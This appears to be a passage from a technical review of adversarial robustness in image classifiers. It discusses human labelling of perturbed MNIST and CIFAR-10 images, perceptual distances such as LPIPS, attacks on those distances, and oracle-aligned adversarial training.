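To change the digit people see with a small perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues started from real images of other digits. Given an 8, their program took each training image of a different digit and tried rotating it by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels in the 28-pixel-wide image, shearing it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit a person reads. The program then kept the transformed image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.

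For the L0 attack, the program marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the brightness range and grouped them into clusters. It then copied different subsets of the clusters into the 8 and used a generative network to score how plausible each result was as a digit. Leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

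For the L-infinity attack, the program moved each pixel's value towards the target digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers chose target digits that gave convincing results, so a 1 always became a 7 or a 4. One of them also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 images of digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

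| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% are probably too high for a 70% threshold. For the L0 attack, the paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 new labels for the same experiment, which brings the total to 100. For the L-infinity attack at 0.3, they report 14. The higher figures would make sense if they also include images for which a new digit received the most votes but less than 70% of them.

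The 18 images without agreement fit neither a class nor ⊥ very well. If half the viewers read an image as a 3 and half as a 5, the image is readable but has no single human label. Such images are easy to produce. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, 246 people labelled 19,943 digits generated near the boundaries between networks' classes, and their answers varied on more than half of the digits.

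### Robust models keep the old label

Tramèr and colleagues next tested several models on the images whose label had changed. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with people. Binary-ABS is a robust model that reduces each pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network was trained on L-infinity attacks of up to 0.3, so it was not trained to withstand the L0 changes or the L-infinity changes of 0.4.

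| Images | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| L0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% by the usual measure at a perturbation size of 0.4, but it correctly classified 8% of the images that people read as a new digit.

Some of these percentages are based on about 20 images, and the undefended network's advantage is not consistent. In the 2019 paper, an undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and on none of the L-infinity images, which was no better than several robust models. Better evidence comes from a series of networks trained with limits from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people less often as the limit increased. Even the network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered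 by 0.3 or more.

The problem affects certified models too. A certificate proves mathematically that, for a stated share of test images, no perturbation within a given radius can make the model's answer wrong. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified an MNIST model at 87% accuracy for a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at 0.4, this model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% of the images (according to the paper's introduction) or 63% (according to its results section). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

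The proof is valid, but it assumes that the clean image's label is correct everywhere within the radius. People's labels show that this assumption is false for many images at a radius of 0.4.

### How a model can be too robust and still accurate

MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so a model can ignore much of the input and still do well on the test set. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most perturbations below 0.5 then have no effect. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in grey, at a brightness of 0.4. People see a 4, but the classifier erases the new strokes and still labels the image a 1.

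Tramèr and colleagues attribute such failures to "overly-robust" features, which predict the label in a dataset and survive large perturbations but do not determine what people see. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though people do not recognise an 8 by counting pixels.

In a simple example, the oracle labels each input by the sign of x1, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second value, x2, is 1 or −1. In the cleaned-up data that researchers use for training and testing, x2 almost always has the same sign as x1. A classifier that uses only x2 is therefore accurate on this data, and no L-infinity perturbation below 1 can change its answer. But a perturbation just above 0.5 can flip the oracle's label, so an attacker with a limit of 0.99 can make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input.

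Teaching the model which changes are irrelevant should help. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that the attacker first rotated and shifted, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered images. Networks trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, a later method, is designed to match the model's predictions to an oracle's at larger limits.

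### Are the MNIST limits simply too large?

These results may be weak evidence about other datasets, because the perturbation limits used on MNIST are unusually large. A change of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 allowed on CIFAR-10, and anyone can see it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defences, still lists 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as standard values.

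The reply has some merit. The 88% success rate required a limit of 0.4. At the standard limit of 0.3, even the images made by hand changed people's label only 26% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues explain that they chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models could withstand non-negligible perturbations. They predict the same trade-off on other tasks once models become that robust.

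They also cite evidence from photographs. A patterned perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and noise of 25/255 can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 images. At 32/255, a limit some defences aimed for, an attacker can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. These perturbations are far smaller than those on MNIST, but they are still two to four times the usual limit of 8/255, and whether the reply succeeds depends on what people see at that limit.

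### Human labels for attacked CIFAR-10 images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* counts the invalid images that the benchmark's own attacks produce at that limit. The network under test labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the whole test set.

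The paper calls 39% of the invalid images "deceptive" because most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Some of these images have features of a bird, a deer or a dog that the clean versions lack. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object, much like the inputs that Tramèr and colleagues assign to ⊥.

None of the 727 images is an invariance example for this network, because the network changed its answer too. But the benchmark counts all of them as failures, including those where the network's new label matches the one people give. If a network kept the original label on a deceptive image, it would make an invariance error, and the benchmark would count that as a success.

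Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate of average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both human figures assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Nobody checked those images, and any invariance errors would be among them.

The count of 727 invalid images could be too high, because some of them may have been hard to recognise before the attack. Only three people rated the images, all from the research team, and the reported averages imply that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. The count could also be too low, because an image is counted as valid if one person confidently labels it correctly, even if everyone else saw a different object. On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images, while the paper counts 72% as valid.

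The share of invalid images probably also depends on which network is attacked. Gaziv and colleagues added perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 to photographs from nine animal categories and showed people each image for 200 milliseconds. Perturbations computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When these perturbations targeted a category chosen in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

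A norm of 30 is large by benchmark standards, because changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12. The experiment therefore does not show that ImageNet benchmark images lose their labels. But it suggests why attacks on a very robust network produce invalid images. Such a network seems to rely more on the features people use, so changing its output often means changing the picture's content. If so, the benchmark's share of invalid images should rise as networks become more robust.

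### The MNIST result since 2020

The MNIST result still holds at the limits Tramèr and colleagues tested. For photographs at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 count supports the weaker conclusion that a minority of attacked images lose their label. That count appears to be the only one published for a standard benchmark, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more indirect.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two attacked images from CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset. Both stayed within the 8/255 limit, which an earlier attack on the same defence had exceeded by up to 20 times because of a programming error. When the images were shown at a lecture in November 2024 with a short list of possible classes, most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort reports that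 such cases are "not infrequently" found among successful attacks on this defence, but two images shown to one audience cannot establish a rate.

Other attacks do preserve the label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns that fooled many models, and they were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. This result does not conflict with the CIFAR-10 count, because the task was easy, with ten visually distinct classes, and the attack does not search for the weakest point of a robust network.

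Reznik and colleagues tested whether four ImageNet networks, trained to withstand perturbations of 4/255, divide images into classes as people do. On pictures designed to make pairs of these networks disagree, each network agreed with individual participants 48.6–51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because participants chose between two labels and exactly one network of each pair could match each choice. But one network could have done clearly better than the others, and none did. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training for stability within a size limit had not given these networks the same class boundaries as people. Because the pictures came from an image generator, the results do not measure how many benchmark images are invalid.

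The scoring has not changed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still defines robust accuracy by the clean image's label and uses a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most common for CIFAR. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network from the CIFAR-10 count as first on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the 727 invalid images are still scored as errors.

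## Trained models used in place of the oracle

Some researchers have replaced the oracle with a trained network or a measure computed from one. They have used a network's internal features to limit how different an altered image may look, a network's predictions to label strongly altered images, and an image generator to make new pictures of a class chosen in advance.

### How LPIPS compares two images

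*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a perceptual distance built from the features of image-recognition networks. LPIPS takes two images and returns a number that is 0 if they are identical and usually larger the more they differ.

One common choice of network is AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Each of its layers turns an image into a grid of positions and holds a list of values, called channels, at each position. The calculation has four steps:

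1. Run both images through the network and record the values in several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its L2 norm, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that channel, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

Suppose a network has one layer with one position and two channels, and both weights are 1. If the first image produces the values (3, 4) and the second (4, 3), step 2 turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The distance is then 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. An image with the values (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the first, because step 2 removes differences in overall strength.

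To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. For each one, a person saw a small patch of an image and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and flaws typical of neural networks' output, but no adversarial perturbations. They then trained the channel weights together with a small network that predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances. For AlexNet, this training fits 1,152 channel weights while AlexNet itself stays fixed.

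People disagree about many of these comparisons, so one person's choice matches another's only 73.9% of the time on average. The L2 norm on pixels matches 63.2% of human choices, and AlexNet's features with equal weights match 68.9%. Fitting the weights to human similarity judgements raises this to 69.8%, so most of the improvement over the pixel norm comes from training on ImageNet labels.

Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose the closer of two distorted patches. To test whether people noticed a change, they also showed two patches in succession and asked whether the two were the same. Measures that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928.

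### A perceptual distance as the limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to replace the size limit. They start from a true perceptual distance, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. Nobody can compute this distance, so they substitute LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. An altered image x′ is adversarial if the target model mislabels it and

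d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the LPIPS distance. The limit represents the requirement that a change be imperceptible. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately leave out changes that people notice but that keep the label, such as a conspicuous sticker.

Their version of LPIPS weights every channel equally, so it doesn't require human similarity judgements. It then takes the square root of the total. In the example above, the distance becomes √0.08, or about 0.28.

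A distance between a trained network's features resembles Wang and colleagues' distance between the oracle's features. The network can be the target model itself or a separate model. If it is the target model, any two images that are close by the chosen distance are also close in the model's features, so Wang and colleagues' condition for robustness holds by construction, whether or not those features resemble the ones people use.

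Laidlaw and colleagues' stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for an image that maximises

(highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 after each search that ends outside the limit. If the last search still ends outside, a final step moves the image back within the limit.

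Perceptual Adversarial Training produces training images with a faster version of this attack that omits the final step, so some of the images exceed the limit. In a test on CIFAR-10, adding the step back reduced accuracy under a combination of attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a smaller effective limit, since training without the step at ε = 0.4 gave results similar to training with it at 0.5.

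### What people saw within the limit

To test the distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an ImageNet photograph and an altered version, each for one second with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven attacks at three limits each. The table covers four of the attacks and gives the share of pairs that participants called different. PPGD is the paper's other perceptual attack, which takes repeated steps measured in LPIPS distance.

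| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Recolouring (0.03, 0.06, 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If a "different" response counts as a detection, the sensitivity d′ is about 1.1 for LPA at a limit of 0.5 and 1.5 for the L-infinity attack at 8/255. Participants therefore noticed LPA at this limit in a fair number of cases, although the paper describes the attack as imperceptible.

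The average AlexNet-based LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated strongly with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but because the correlation uses averages, it doesn't establish that LPIPS correctly ranks individual images. At the same distance limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, though PPGD may have used less of the permitted distance.

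The main benefit of Perceptual Adversarial Training was robustness to attacks not used in training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five of the L-infinity, L2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks. By this measure, their network's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on one of the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that changes people find about equally visible have very different sizes in pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances, so one LPIPS limit can cover them all.

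This breadth came with lower accuracy. On unaltered images, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the two main versions of the method classified about 29% and 30% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on such attacks. LPA reduced the accuracy of every network in the comparison to below 10%.

### What became of LPIPS

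Later researchers have kept the feature distance but often changed the network that computes it, partly because attackers can fool LPIPS too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes two replacements. R-LPIPS is adversarially trained to predict which patch people find closer. LipSim uses a network whose output cannot change by more than its input does, so the distance can be certified against small perturbations. *Position* (2024) reports that other researchers combined LPIPS-based training with a regularisation term and improved robustness to unforeseen attacks.

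*ZeroPur* (2024), a defence that tries to remove adversarial perturbations from images, computes LPIPS with the classifier it protects and explicitly drops the aim of approximating human judgement.

The original metric is also still used to score attacks. *DASH* (2025) uses it as one measure of the visual quality of adversarial images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the AlexNet version to judge how well hidden backdoor triggers are. These triggers are patterns that make a tampered model misbehave. The paper notes that people are generally thought to notice differences above 0.5.

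Such a cutoff applies only to the version of the distance it was set for. Laidlaw and colleagues' limit of 0.5 would be 0.25 if the distance were defined without the square root, and they found that distances computed with AlexNet were about twice those computed with ResNet-50.

### Two sets of altered images

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, wanted models to withstand visible changes as long as a person would still give the same label. They kept the L-infinity limit but divided the images within it into two sets. In the notation used here, with g(x) as the oracle's label:

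- The oracle-invariant set contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_∞ < ε and g(x′) = g(x).
- The oracle-sensitive set contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_∞ < ε and g(x′) ≠ g(x).

Unlike Tramèr and colleagues' sensitivity and invariance examples, these sets do not depend on the target model's predictions. Ideally, the model should keep its label on the first set and match the oracle's new label on the second. Addepalli and colleagues do not require any particular prediction on images that the oracle cannot label.

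Ordinary adversarial training requires the original label for every perturbed image, so the network must still learn "frog" when an attack within 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer. Addepalli and colleagues use this conflict between label and appearance to explain why raising the training limit on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.12% to 64.93%. Three other training methods lost 5 to 9 percentage points. The conflict probably contributes to these losses, but larger perturbations may also just be harder to learn from.

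### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Asking people to label images during training would be too expensive, so Addepalli and colleagues try to control whether a perturbation changes the label by choosing which network they compute it from. They rely on perturbations from an ordinary network usually preserving the label, while large perturbations from a robust network tend to make the image resemble another class. Gaziv and colleagues later confirmed this difference with people.

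For CIFAR-10, the attack limit rises from 4/255 to 16/255 during training. Up to 12/255, the method is ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities as the clean one. Above 12/255, training alternates between two steps.

In the step for label-preserving attacks, the program looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

classification error on x + δ − λ × LPIPS(x, x + δ)

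The penalty discourages changes that alter the picture's features. The network then learns to give x + δ the same probabilities as x. During this phase λ rises from 0 to 1.

In the other step, the program computes a stronger attack without the penalty, at a limit of at least 16/255, and treats the network's prediction on the result as a substitute for the oracle's. It then cuts the perturbation down to the current limit and trains the network on that weaker image towards the mixture

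α × prediction on the clean image + (1 − α) × prediction on the strongly attacked image

with α falling from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the clean image a probability of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", and the strongly attacked image 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.76 for "frog" and 0.24 for "deer".

The network therefore learns to be less certain, but "frog" remains its top prediction. With α at 0.8, a new class can have the highest probability in the mixture only if its probability on the clean image was within 0.25 of the original class's. This falls well short of the stated ideal of matching the oracle's new label, but the same weighting limits the damage when the stand-in is wrong. If the strong attack has fooled the network and a person would still see a frog, the mistaken "deer" prediction makes up only a fifth of the training target.

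### Which network should measure the distance?

Addepalli and colleagues report that LPIPS failed to separate oracle-invariant from oracle-sensitive images when computed with a standard AlexNet, the version that Laidlaw and colleagues found closest to human judgement. LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 separated them well. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute LPIPS from the network they are training, using a running average of its weights for stability.

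The two results are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues' participants reported whether they saw any difference, while the second test concerned whether the label had changed. A distance can track visibility well without distinguishing noise that preserves the label from an equally visible change that alters it, such as added antlers.

However, the second test counted attacks computed from an ordinary network as oracle-invariant and attacks computed from an adversarially trained one as oracle-sensitive, without using human labels. An adversarially trained network's features probably respond more to attacks on similar networks, so those features might separate the two groups even if people saw no change of class in either.

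Addepalli and colleagues also prove that some value of λ makes the attack label-preserving. Their proof lets λ grow without limit, so that the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective and forces the LPIPS distance towards zero. The proof guarantees little in practice, because a very large λ also makes the attack too weak to fool the network. They chose λ = 1 by looking at example images and tuning for the best results.

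### Results of the training method

On CIFAR-10 with a large network, the method classified 85.32% of unaltered images correctly, almost the same as AWP, the strongest earlier method, at 85.36%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for AWP. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used Square and RayS, two attacks that search without gradients and so tend to keep the oracle's label. Under these attacks, the method's accuracy was 35.31%, compared with 30.87% for AWP.

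Their tests on a smaller network show how much each part of the method contributes. GAMA in the table is a gradient-based attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | GAMA, 8/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 16/255, no stand-in | 71.64% | 47.59% | 31.75% |
| Rising limit, no stand-in | 77.16% | 50.49% | 32.01% |
| Rising limit, mixed predictions only | 78.47% | 50.60% | 31.37% |
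| Rising limit, LPIPS penalty only | 79.29% | 50.60% | 31.23% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 31.16% |

Raising the limit gradually adds 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, and the two stand-ins together add another 3.1. The stand-ins don't improve accuracy under Square at 16/255, the attack in the table meant to represent larger label-preserving changes. LPIPS is not essential, since replacing it with a network trained to recognise whether a perturbation follows the shapes in its image gave 80.56%, 50.75% and 31.17% on the same three measures.

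The method represents the label-preserving requirement, but its schedule still relies on assumptions about visibility. Addepalli and colleagues treat perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible in their goals for CIFAR-10, yet they also cite imperceptibility to justify ordinary training up to 12/255. A poster on the method by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits*, calls 12/255 the "perceptual limit". The later count of invalid images at 8/255 suggests that even perturbations of that size do not always preserve the label. In response, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* calls for attacks that take an image's validity into account.

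Addepalli and colleagues also observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller limits than high-contrast ones.

### Replacing the network with directions in the data

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, also aim to preserve the label, but they don't use a trained model in place of the oracle. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and they estimate these directions using lines from an image to training images of other classes. Their measure, Projected Displacement, divides the distance a perturbation moves along each unsafe direction by the distance at which the label changes in that direction. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios.

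In the two-value example, the oracle's margin is x1. If the clean input is (1, 0) and a training input of the other class is (−1, 0), the unsafe direction points along x1. The harmless change (0, −100) therefore has a threat of 0, while the change (−1.2, 0), which flips the label, has a threat of 1.2.

The result depends on which training inputs are available. If another training input lies at (−1, −2), the line to it runs diagonally and reaches the boundary at a distance of √2. The change (0, −100) has a component of 100/√2 along this line, so its threat is 50 even though it does not change the label.

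Muthukumar and colleagues report that on ImageNet their measure assigns low threat to noise, blur and compression with large pixel norms, but not to changes that alter the label. They found it competitive with DreamSim, a perceptual distance fine-tuned on human similarity judgements, at separating these two kinds of change.

### A generator that supplies the label

Song and colleagues do not start from a clean image, so they need neither a size limit nor a perceptual distance. Their stand-in is a class-conditional generator, a network G that takes a list of random numbers z and a class y and returns a picture G(z, y). They train it alongside a second network that judges whether pictures look real and recognises their class. If the generator were perfect, the oracle would always give G(z, y) the label y. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial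 Objects Using Generative Models*, state this assumption as a formula:

g(G(z, y)) = y for every z and y

The attacker requests a class, such as the digit 3, and adjusts z until the target model gives the picture another label. The search keeps z near a random starting point so that results vary. It can also require the auxiliary classifier, the class-recognising part of the second network, to assign the picture to the requested class. Song and colleagues switched this check off for MNIST, so during that search the picture's correct label was assumed to be the requested class.

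They then tested the assumption with human labelers. For each of two certified MNIST models, they generated 1,000 misclassified pictures per digit and had five workers label each one. The majority label matched the requested digit for 86.6% of the pictures made against the first model and 88.8% for the second, compared with 99.6% in their trial on ordinary digits. For the digit 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%.

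The search may explain part of the gap between generated and ordinary digits, because it selects pictures that the target model classifies as a digit other than the one requested. The model may be wrong about such a picture, or the generator may have drawn the wrong digit. Suppose 2% of a generator's pictures show the wrong digit, and the target model classifies those correctly but misclassifies 2% of the rest. About half of the selected pictures are then generator errors. Song and colleagues argue that the target model is more likely to be wrong, but their argument relies on what they call strong assumptions.

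All five workers gave the same label to only about half of the generated pictures, depending on the dataset.

A generated image has no original whose label it could preserve, so the requested class stands for its correct label instead. This does not ensure that the image looks unmodified. When Song and colleagues paired generated digits with real ones, people picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time for one model and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. Images from perturbation attacks strong enough to succeed about as often were easier to spot, and people picked them out 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

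Kotuliak and colleagues also used a generator, but did not ask it for a particular class. They searched the outputs of an existing logo generator for logos that a traffic-sign detector would mistake for signs, assuming that people would see none of the outputs as signs. This assumption is easier to satisfy than the assumption that a generator produces a particular digit, though the search could still find a logo that people would take for a sign. *Position* suggests using generative models to learn the range of realistic perturbations for adversarial training, instead of defining that range with a perceptual distance.

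## How a stand-in model departs from human sight

A stand-in model can be wrong about a change to an image in two ways. If it gives a new label when people keep the old one, an evaluation discards a true adversarial example. If it keeps the old label when people give a new one, an evaluation counts a correct answer by the target model as a mistake.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

Both errors appear in the two-value example. The target model's margin for class A is x1 + 3 × x2, and the oracle's is x1. Both label the clean input (1, 0) as A. The table shows the class A margins after two changes to this input, each with a different stand-in.

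| Stand-in's margin | Change | Target model | Oracle | Stand-in | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.5 × x2 | (0, −2.5) | −6.5 | 1 | −0.25 | Wrong rejection |
| x1 − 0.5 × x2 | (−1.4, −1) | −3.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | Wrong acceptance |

The first stand-in shares the target model's flaw of giving x2 a positive weight, although the oracle ignores x2. Both models switch to B at (1, −2.5), so, judged by the stand-in, the change seems to have altered the true label. The second stand-in gives x2 a negative weight. At (−0.4, −1), the low x2 raises this stand-in's margin enough to offset the fall in x1, so it still outputs A. The oracle and the target model both switch to B, so the target model is correct.

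In this example, a shared flaw causes only wrong rejections. The first stand-in can output A where the oracle outputs B only if x2 is positive and more than twice the size of x1. The target model then also outputs A, so the attack has failed. The opposite flaw causes only wrong acceptances, because every true adversarial example here has a negative x2, and a negative x2 raises the second stand-in's margin. A network with thousands of input values can have both kinds of flaw. Wrong rejections make the target model look more robust than it is, and wrong acceptances make it look less robust.

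An attacker's search can also find a stand-in's errors more often than chance would. Lowering x2 by 1 reduces the target model's margin by 3 and raises the second stand-in's by 0.5, so the attack can lower x1 as well and still keep the second stand-in's margin positive. With ε = 1.4, the sign formula leads to (−0.4, −1.4), where the second stand-in's margin is 0.3 and the oracle's label is B. A stand-in that agrees with people on nearly all ordinary images may therefore disagree with them on many of the images an attack produces.

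### Attacks on perceptual distances

A perceptual distance used to limit perturbations makes the same two errors. It wrongly rejects an altered image that looks like the original but measures as far from it, and wrongly accepts one that looks different but measures as close. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) produced both errors in LPIPS, a distance that compares images by a trained network's features.

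One experiment looked for images that LPIPS wrongly accepts as close to a photograph. It used the LPIPS distance between the photograph and a slightly noisy copy as the limit, then moved the photograph's pixels as far towards an unrelated picture as that limit allowed. With LPIPS computed from the network VGG-16, the resulting images looked wildly different from the photograph and were about 16 times as far from it in the L2 norm as the noisy copy was.

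To get wrong rejections, Kettunen and colleagues raised the LPIPS distance as far as possible while keeping the L2 norm small. The altered images looked much like the originals, but the LPIPS distance between the two averaged 3.1 times the mean distance between different photographs in the dataset. They used the small L2 norm as a substitute for human judgement and showed sample pictures, but did not test observers. The lack of observer tests matters more for this attack than for the first, where the differences are obvious.

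Both attacks are possible because LPIPS is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that, for small changes of equal L2 norm, the LPIPS distance in the most sensitive direction is on average about 112 million times the distance in the least sensitive one. An attacker can therefore make large changes along the insensitive directions and stay within the LPIPS limit, or exceed the limit with a tiny change along a sensitive one.

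Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and resizings of both images. It reduced the figure of 16 to 3.0 and that of 3.1 to 0.63, and predicted human choices about as well as LPIPS. Random transformations do not protect classifiers in this way. The researchers suggest that a distance is harder to attack than a classifier because the attacker has to control values throughout the network, not only its final output.

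Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested a wider range of distances on the human comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 cases where everyone agreed which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, then perturbed the closer patch to make the distance rank it as farther. The table shows how often each distance matched people before the attack, and how many of those correct rankings each of two attacks reversed. The first attack could change each pixel value by up to about 4 steps out of 255, and the second could change only one pixel. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while DISTS uses a network's features and tolerates small differences in texture.

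| Distance | Matches people | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |

The version of LPIPS that agreed best with people was among the easiest to attack, and the plain L2 norm was among the hardest, so agreement on ordinary distortions is a poor guide to how well a distance resists attack. Ghildyal and Liu assume that the attack would not change people's rankings, and they base this on pixel differences and their own inspection of the images. The assumption is plausible for changes of 4 steps, since people had agreed unanimously on the original ranking.

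### Does it help to use several distances?

Researchers can respond by using several distances at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because attackers can target individual measures, and the measures can disagree on adversarial images. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) reports SSIM and LPIPS only as measures of closeness to the original image and notes that a claim about human perception would require a separate evaluation.

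Combining stand-ins works well if their flaws differ. In the two-value example, the two stand-ins' margins average to x1, which is the oracle's margin, so any label both stand-ins give is correct. But if the second stand-in had the margin x1 + x2, both would wrongly reject (0, −2.5).

Perceptual distances seem to share flaws. Ghildyal and Liu made adversarial images against the AlexNet version of LPIPS by slightly moving pixels, then tested them on other distances. The images reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 6% for the VGG version of LPIPS, although E-LPIPS was supposed to be more robust. Adding small changes to the pixel values raised these figures to 33% and 43%. The L2 norm was much less affected, with 12% of its rankings reversed.

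### Robust and certified distances

Another response is to train the distance to withstand attacks. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) refitted the channel weights of LPIPS on perturbed patches. They first showed that perturbations of 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13 steps of 255, raised the ordinary LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all validation images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. R-LPIPS distances stayed far below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the perturbations nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because Laidlaw and colleagues' participants called 39% of image pairs different when an attack used only 8 steps.

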